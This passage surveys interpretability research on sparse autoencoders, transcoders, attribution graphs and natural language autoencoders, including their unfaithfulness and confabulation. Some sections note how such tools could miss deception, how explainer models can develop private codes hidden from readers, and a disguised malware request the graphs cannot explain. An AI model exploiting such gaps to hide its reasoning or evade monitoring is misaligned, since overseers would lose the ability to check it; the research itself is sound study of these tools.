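Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and this choice changes what the latents represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE, such as one that fired on the phrase "make sure", tended to improve it, so the smaller SAE had been missing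 information. Latents that resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE counted the same information twice.

Researchers should not simply use the largest SAE they can train, because larger SAEs also combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes along perpendicular directions. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. For a blue square, the "blue" and "square" latents are each active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination. Its "blue square" latent points along (blue + square)/√2 and is active at strength √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the larger one has the lower loss, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

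To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

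The Einstein latent is clearly not the only way to divide up the activations, but its parts may be no closer to the network's own units. The meta-SAE is also an external module with a sparsity constraint, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on. Leask and colleagues don't claim that it finds the network's basic units, and they are uncertain whether such units exist.

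### Absorption

Training for sparsity can also leave gaps in a latent that otherwise looks reliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent for Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". The activations still contain this information, since a linear probe can read the first letter of "short" from them and the model can spell the word.

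Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. On most S words the activation h contains s, and on "short", which also starts with S, it contains s + t. An SAE with separate latents for s and t has a sparsity penalty of 2λ on "short". The penalty falls to 1.41λ if the "short" latent has decoder direction (s + t)/√2 and the "starts with S" latent is zero on that word. An encoder can do this by computing max(0, s·h − t·h) for the "starts with S" latent, which gives 1 when h = s and 0 when h = s + t. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption because the more specific latent has absorbed the general concept.

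They confirmed it with interventions. On the token "short", ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent before ablating it, the large effect disappeared. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as aligned with that direction as the main latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

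In a toy model with four features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent is inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

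Absorption is an artefact of the training objective, and retraining with a new random seed wouldn't necessarily reveal it. It matters most when somebody uses a latent as a detector. A latent that seems to track deception, for example, may miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents. Looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap.

### What the SAE leaves out

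An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so the activation has two parts:

h = ĥ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. When researchers ablate a latent, they often add ε back so that the SAE's errors don't affect the output. This keeps the experiment clean, but it also means that part of the behaviour can depend on ε, which no latent describes. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, point to earlier work by Samuel Marks and co-workers in which a significant part of some causal effects ran through this error.

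The error can contain features as well as noise. In the experiment by Leask and colleagues, the SAE with 768 latents had no latent for "make sure". Its mean squared error was 2.70 without that phrase and 3.29 with it. For the SAE that had the latent, the error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The rare planted features also ended up in the error. An explanation based only on latents may therefore be worst for unusual inputs, which researchers often want to understand.

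Inserting an SAE into a model can change the model's behaviour considerably. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE with about 69 active latents raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.145, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 13%.

### Training on the output

Braun and colleagues changed the objective to deal with this problem. They replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the frozen network, and trained the SAE to keep the network's next-token probabilities the same. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with and without the SAE, plus the usual sparsity penalty. They call this end-to-end training. A second version also penalises differences from the original activations in all later layers. They compared three SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small:

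| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained only on the output raised the loss by the same amount as the ordinary SAE while using fewer than half as many active latents. At equal sparsity, both end-to-end methods raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. An ordinary SAE therefore uses many of its latents to represent variation that has little effect on the output, as the example with directions a and b would suggest.

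Training only on the output has the same weakness as distributed alignment search. The SAE can produce the right probabilities by sending unusual activations through the later layers. Braun and colleagues found that activations in those layers differed from the originals much more than with an ordinary SAE, and that the latents weren't robust across random seeds. Adding the penalty on later layers brought their activations close to those produced by an ordinary SAE, with little loss of efficiency. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

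Even with this improved objective, the sparsity penalty determines how the reconstruction is divided into latents. The network receives only the sum ĥ, so its output is the same whether that sum comes from separate "blue" and "square" latents or from one "blue square" latent. End-to-end training is good evidence that the reconstruction as a whole contains what the network needs, but it doesn't discourage the SAE from combining or absorbing concepts.

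### Training on the model's own text

Another proposal is to train SAEs on text the model itself generates. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs learn spurious latents from text unlike anything the model would produce. They prompted each model with only the start-of-text token, let it write about 100 million tokens, and trained TopK SAEs on that text.

When sparse autoencoders were trained on Pythia 2.8B's own text, 29% of latents reappeared with a different seed, compared with 13–22% when they were trained on datasets of instructions, which the model had not been trained to follow. For Pythia 1.4B, using the model's own text gave little improvement, since the figure was 71% both for that text and for two of the three instruction datasets. Ordinary web text usually worked at least as well as the model's own text. In Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% of latents reappeared after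 training on the model's own text, compared with 9.4% and 10.7% for two web datasets. Each comparison used only two seeds.

Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", latents that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. Autoencoders trained on the model's own text had fewer of these in five of the seven models compared. But such a latent may not be fake, because a network may have a real internal signal for unpredictable text, and a latent for that signal should fire on random tokens. Training on a model's own text can avoid a poor choice of data, but the evidence so far doesn't show that the resulting latents are closer to what the network uses.

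### Testing individual latents

Despite these problems, a particular latent can still affect the output. The "short" latent in Gemma passed a demanding causal test. Ablating it removed the model's information about the first letter, and the effect depended on one identified direction. In their experiment on false answers, Tiwari and colleagues also found a small set of latents whose ablation changed many more answers than random ablations did. Once an intervention has supported a candidate direction from the SAE, as in these cases, how the SAE arrived at it matters less, though the usual cautions about unnatural activations still apply.

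The test supports a claim about the direction, but not necessarily the latent's label. Before the test, anyone would have described Gemma's "short" latent as a detector for one word, but it also carries the word's first letter. Researchers therefore need to check both the inputs on which a latent fires and those on which it should fire but doesn't.

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of a list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This pragmatic view is a reasonable defence of using SAEs to generate hypotheses. If a latent suggests that a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue, a researcher can ablate the latent and see whether the classifier changes its answer. This test works even if another SAE would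 have split the cue in two.

The defence doesn't extend to claims about everything in a model. Some researchers hoped that a complete list of features would let them verify statements such as "this model will never lie". But the absence of a latent for lying in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, because another SAE may have that latent, a larger SAE may split it into several, and the reconstruction error may contain information about lying that the latents miss.

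## Does a trained replacement for a layer compute in the same way as the layer?

SAE latents describe a layer's activations, but to explain a behaviour, a researcher also has to know how the latents in one layer produce those in the next. The MLPs in between make this difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a latent is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect through an MLP depends on what else is active. They therefore train a wider and sparser stand-in for the MLP, called a transcoder:

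ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is a prediction of its output y. Transcoders make it easy to calculate one latent's direct influence on a later one. This influence is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its output direction and the later latent's input direction, plus any influence that passes between them through attention heads.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's latents are interpretable and reconstruct the activations, they are at least a valid description of what the activations contain. A transcoder can have interpretable latents and predict a layer's output accurately, yet compute that output differently from the layer. Olah calls this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness.

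### A layer with known units

*Sparse Transformer* tests a transcoder and an SAE on a small language model whose units are known. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at once, so the layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions. When both modules had the right dictionary size and number of active latents, the transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

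For each neuron, they then found the latent with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, while random directions would reach about 0.24. Predicting the output from the layer's input clearly helps find the layer's own units. But a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45°, even though the transcoder's predictions were almost perfect and it was given information that nobody has about an ordinary network.

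### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E(ℓ) is that layer's encoder, and D(k→ℓ) is the decoder from latents in layer k to the MLP output in layer ℓ. If several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, one latent can replace the whole chain, which shortens the resulting circuit.

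The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. A version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

The researchers can then build a replacement model by swapping every MLP for the transcoder's predictions and leaving attention as it is. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, so the transcoder has to work on activations unlike those it was trained on. In the 18-layer model, the replacement picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. However, Barez and colleagues note that the model was relatively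 small.

### An exact match on one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record its attention patterns (each head's weights on the tokens) and normalisation denominators, and hold both fixed in the replacement. They also record the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. The replacement's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly on this prompt.

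The error term makes the local replacement match the MLP on the original input, however poor the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP computes y = x² and the transcoder computes 2x. When x = 3, the MLP returns 9 and the transcoder returns 6, so the error term is 3. A transcoder that always returned zero would also match, with an error term of 9. But the error term stays fixed when the input changes. If a researcher raises x to 4, the MLP returns 16, while the local replacement using the first transcoder returns 8 + 3 = 11.

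Because the remaining nonlinearities are fixed, the direct effects between latents are linear, and the researchers can draw them as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the change in t's input per unit of s. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold is applied. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

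Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nothing in the graph explains them. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of errors. The completeness score is more lenient and measures the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors. A representative cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence still started at error nodes. The corresponding graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37. Their completeness scores were closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. In another example, a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how Haiku had recognised the request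 as one to refuse.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows information flowing from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph starts from the chosen letter and omits how the model found the right answer.

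Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, reports that several groups have built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings. These replications make a coding error unlikely, but they don't test the assumptions the versions share.

### Checking the graph against the original network

Since the exact match proves nothing, the evidence has to come from interventions on the original network. Ameisen and colleagues change the activation of a group of latents, insert the resulting change into the original's MLP outputs, and check whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which made the last digit wrong but preserved the approximate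 size. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9. If so, reversing the latents for "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains why this kind of test provides some evidence. When researchers replaced a latent for Texas with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". The latents belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model, and a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. However, research on distributed alignment search has shown that an intervention can produce the predicted answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. The risk is greater here because Ameisen and colleagues usually change several latents at once, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect.

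The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original network. When the same changes were made in the original network and the local replacement, the resulting changes in activation one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors, but on this test they did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and clearly worse on their size. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether a graph will predict the effects of interventions several layers away.

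Agreement on the next token can be just as misleading. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used per-layer transcoders to study how Qwen-3 models extract facts about a user, decide whether to update them, and answer from them. For the smallest model, the replacement's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time, but the prompts ended partway through a fixed template, which makes the next token much easier to predict. For each operation, they ablated the ten latents ranked most important and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change from ablating random active latents in the same layers. The two changes differed by 0.26 for deciding whether to update a fact. For extracting facts and answering from them, they differed by 0.004 and 0.012, neither distinguishable from zero, so the top-ranked latents had no detectably greater effect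 than random ones.

### The absolute-value layer

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn a computation that the original layer doesn't perform. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two neurons per number are enough:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly these neurons.

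Olah then repeats one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, …), many times in the training data. The original layer stays the same and treats p like any other input. But the transcoder learns a new latent, which adds

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. For example, let λ = 1 and b = 2. On the repeated input, p·x = 3, so the latent has the value 1 and returns p, which is correct. The neuron solution needs three active latents for this input, one for each 1, so the new latent saves two. If an input has only one or two nonzero numbers, p·x is at most 2 and the latent stays silent, so it does no harm on most of the other data.

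For the input x = (1, 1, 0.5, 0, …), the layer returns the same list, since none of the numbers are negative. The new latent has p·x = 2.5 and an activation of 0.5. If the latents for single numbers are inactive, the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …). Changing only the third number has halved the first two outputs. In Olah's trained example, the latents for single numbers had shifted so that they no longer activated on p, but whether they are also inactive near p depends on their exact weights.

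This kind of latent formed only when the data contained a repeated input and training penalised active latents. Real text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so transcoders for language models may well meet both conditions. A latent for a repeated passage can be faithful if the language model has memorised the passage too, and is an artefact only if the transcoder alone has memorised it. One can't tell which is the case from the text that activates the latent.

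### Matching the slopes

The two computations agree at p but respond differently to small changes there. The Jacobian, a matrix of slopes, records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are

| | Original layer | Transcoder with λ = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
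| Slopes of output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The output error is zero, but six slopes are wrong. Olah therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of computation, but multiplying both by a random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the latent for p, although the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

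Olah also gives a more general reason to compare Jacobians. A layer's weights reveal its mechanism, but different weights can implement the same mechanism. For instance, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the Jacobian. A ReLU layer's Jacobian is the sum of one simple matrix per active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights. Comparing Jacobians over many inputs therefore also captures which neurons are active together.

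Olah cautions that a transcoder can satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but very negative biases, which are barely active but still contribute steep slopes. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents discourages this. He adds that matching the layer's slopes perfectly may be undesirable if the network uses superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, activating it also changes the layer's sensitivity to nine other combinations that those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that copied all of those slopes would be modelling interference. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and tests the penalty only on toy problems.

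### Skipping intermediate steps

A per-layer transcoder has to match the network's output after every MLP, which limits how much its computation can differ from the network's. Olah compares this to two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step, and so are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder must also match every MLP's output, but it can predict a later MLP's output directly from latents in an earlier layer.

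*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the usual sparsity penalties reward this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues use the penalty

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of all of latent i's output vectors joined into one. Suppose two layers each need an output vector of length 1. Two latents, one per layer, have a joined length of 1 each. A single early latent that writes both vectors has a joined length of √2. While the tanh is roughly linear, the early latent costs 1.41 units and the pair costs 2. When the tanh is close to its maximum, the costs are about 1 and 2. Either way, it is cheaper to do the second layer's work early.

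The paper demonstrates this with a handmade network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. There are only 16 possible inputs, four of which make the expression true. The cross-layer transcoder learned latents in the first layer that activate on combinations of inputs and write the final answer directly. Its outputs were perfect, but no latent in the second layer was active.

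The difference matters even if the transcoder is right on all 16 inputs. If a researcher overwrites the results of the first layer, the network's answer can change, while the transcoder's answer stays the same because it depends only on the original inputs. However, lookup tables become impractical when there are many possible inputs, so a toy example with 16 is weak evidence about language models. Merging layers can also be correct if the layers only strengthen the same signal.

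Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of skipping in their own work. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show latents for Copenhagen activating one for Denmark, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. They acknowledge that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

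The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph also contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed "sell" to "selling". The same latents were active on an invented licence, and suppressing them there had a similar effect. This supports the per-layer explanation, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer transcoder could have introduced an intermediate step that the model does not use.

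### Latents that copy neurons

If a transcoder does find the layer's own computation, some of its latents might simply be the layer's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such latents in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two vectors of input weights and computes

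a = σ(g) · u

where g and u are the dot products of the input with the two vectors. A strongly positive activation means that the input points roughly along the sum of the vectors, and a strongly negative one usually means that it points along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

Here, a neuron feature is a latent whose input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Neuron features were few but very active. In the second half of one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they made up 7% of the dictionary but 53% of latent activity. A neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, so it seems to capture only some of the neuron's uses.

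Shabalin and Piotrowski put the share of late-layer activity at over 50%, but the figure depends on the threshold and the layers measured. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, the share ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders. With a threshold of 0.6 at a single layer two-thirds of the way through, it ranged from 38% to 83%. The share was usually lower in early layers.

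They also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random starting weights. A latent counted as shared if the other transcoder had one with similar input and output directions:

| Latents in dictionary | Shared between runs | Shared latents that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
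| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

The largest dictionary has about 30 times as many latents as the smallest but only about twice as many shared ones. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units when split by sign, so the number of reproducible latents levels off close to the layer's own unit count.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but their results for another design don't support such a strong claim. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 shared latents but only 13,000 neuron features. At least four-fifths of the shared latents were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these.

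It also reports that, in TopK transcoders, latents that weren't neuron features "barely move" from their random starting directions. Their median cosine similarity with the start was 0.48. As with the partly frozen SAEs, this allows a large learned component, here with a length of √(1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.88. Changing the starting point gives better evidence that training leaves the directions undetermined. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at neuron directions, the share of latents with an input direction at least loosely similar to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, with little harm to reconstruction.

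### Neuron features and the layer's slopes

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's, as Olah had proposed. They measured the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05. In the late layers of all six Gemma transcoders they tested, keeping only the most active neurons, which requires no extra training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

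Most of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's slopes therefore comes from latents that copy neurons. The remaining latents may still help to predict the output, but they don't respond to small changes as the layer does. The paper tests only small changes, so it doesn't show whether larger interventions would give the same result.

A case study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B did use interventions. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP, and ablating them lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same subspace, and ablating all of them lowered accuracy to 30.6%. They attribute the effect to the 63 latents that closely match neurons and regard the other 24 as artefacts, since ablating those alone had almost no effect. But ablating the 63 alone lowered accuracy only to 75.2%, so the other 24 must matter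 once the 63 are gone, perhaps because they carry some of the same information.

### Good predictions and good reconstructions

Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders beat neurons on every measure when they set all but the most active neurons to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same at first. In Gemma 3 4B, the squared error of the pruned neurons was larger than the variance of the layer's output. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output:

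ŷ = W y_pruned + b

They trained the correction, W and b, to reduce both the reconstruction error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replacement's next-token probabilities and the original's. With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower divergence than the transcoders in every model tested but reconstructed the layer less accurately. Adding a direct path from the layer's input improved the reconstruction without reducing the divergence, so some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the output.

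The comparison is biased towards the neurons, because the transcoders received no such correction. The map is small next to a transcoder, but it has about 6.6 million weights per layer for Gemma 3 4B, and it was trained on the same measure on which the neurons won. End-to-end training had also helped SAEs to preserve the output. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per token carry most of what later layers need, but a transcoder with the same extra training might do as well or better.

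### What neurons miss

Transcoder latents were clearly better than neurons at detecting common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the latent or neuron in the first six layers that best distinguished the pair from either word alone. They then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair for 75.6% of the selected latents and none of the selected neurons. The design of the transcoder mattered a great deal, since the figures for two Qwen 3 4B transcoders were only 21.7% and 2.6%. On 113 broader classification tasks, however, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single latent in all eight models tested.

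A transcoder can separate the concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", one active neuron responded to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". Some latents in one transcoder combined several of these neurons and responded most strongly only to "red". These latents are easier to interpret than the neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the original model represents such concepts, because a transcoder can learn a useful combination of neurons even if no later layer uses it.

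## Can a language model that describes activations be believed?

Language models often label neurons and latents based on text that activates them. Some researchers train a language model to take an activation vector as input and describe it in words. These descriptions are easy to read, but a language model can add far more of its own content than a probe or an SAE can. It has learned a lot about the world, it can guess the rest of a text from a few clues, and it writes fluently whether or not there is anything to describe.

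### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that text alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses English in place of an SAE's latents.

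The researchers take a residual-stream activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. They insert it into the verbaliser's prompt where the vector for a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description z. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns its final activation into an estimate ĥ(z). Training minimises the average of

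‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

with all activations scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both copies trained on these guesses before the main training. After this first stage, the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised this to 60–80%. A penalty for drifting from the initial style helps keep the text readable.

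Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The two copies could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could simply repeat the text that produced the activation. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

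### What the training rewards

During training, the descriptions improved on five tests in which a grader used them to recover information that the activation should contain. Some of the gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions for the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text.

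The descriptions also contained many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also true more often. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. This measure is harsh, because a claim about what the model predicts next may be correct even if the text so far doesn't support it. But when the researchers trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims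 and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved.

The objective rewards a description for moving the reconstruction closer to h, rather than for being true. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the reconstructor must return a vector of length 1. If it returns (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is 2, the same as with no description, so a true and informative description gets no credit.

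False claims may not lower the reconstruction score either. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes lowered the score noticeably. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since a related control succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic that the activation did contain.

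Dingeto also trained small NLAs on template sentences with known content, and private codes appeared in all five standard runs. In such a code, the verbaliser might always write "red" when the activation contains "blue", and the reconstructor can learn to undo the swap. Translating the description into French would leave the code intact, but a separately trained reconstructor wouldn't have learned to undo the swap. When Dingeto substituted one, reconstruction depended on 8–23% of the code words, down from 53–89%, and it still depended on the true claims. The paraphrasing tests on Anthropic's NLAs therefore can't rule out such codes, though Dingeto demonstrated them only in the synthetic setting.

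### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of writing an open description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

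h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

NLA training needs no known answers, so an NLA's descriptions can reveal something that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and in one case the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers into English. If they had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, the question would have suggested an answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they don't express uncertainty because they weren't trained to.

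### Removing the activation

If an explainer does just as well without the activation, its success is not evidence that it read the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied this test to two earlier methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no extra training. The other method trains a verbaliser to answer questions, and activation oracles build on it. On a benchmark covering six categories of facts, such as a country's currency, the trained verbaliser averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The same model also averaged 0.64 when given only the original text and the question. Ministral 8B did better with only the text and question than with either method.

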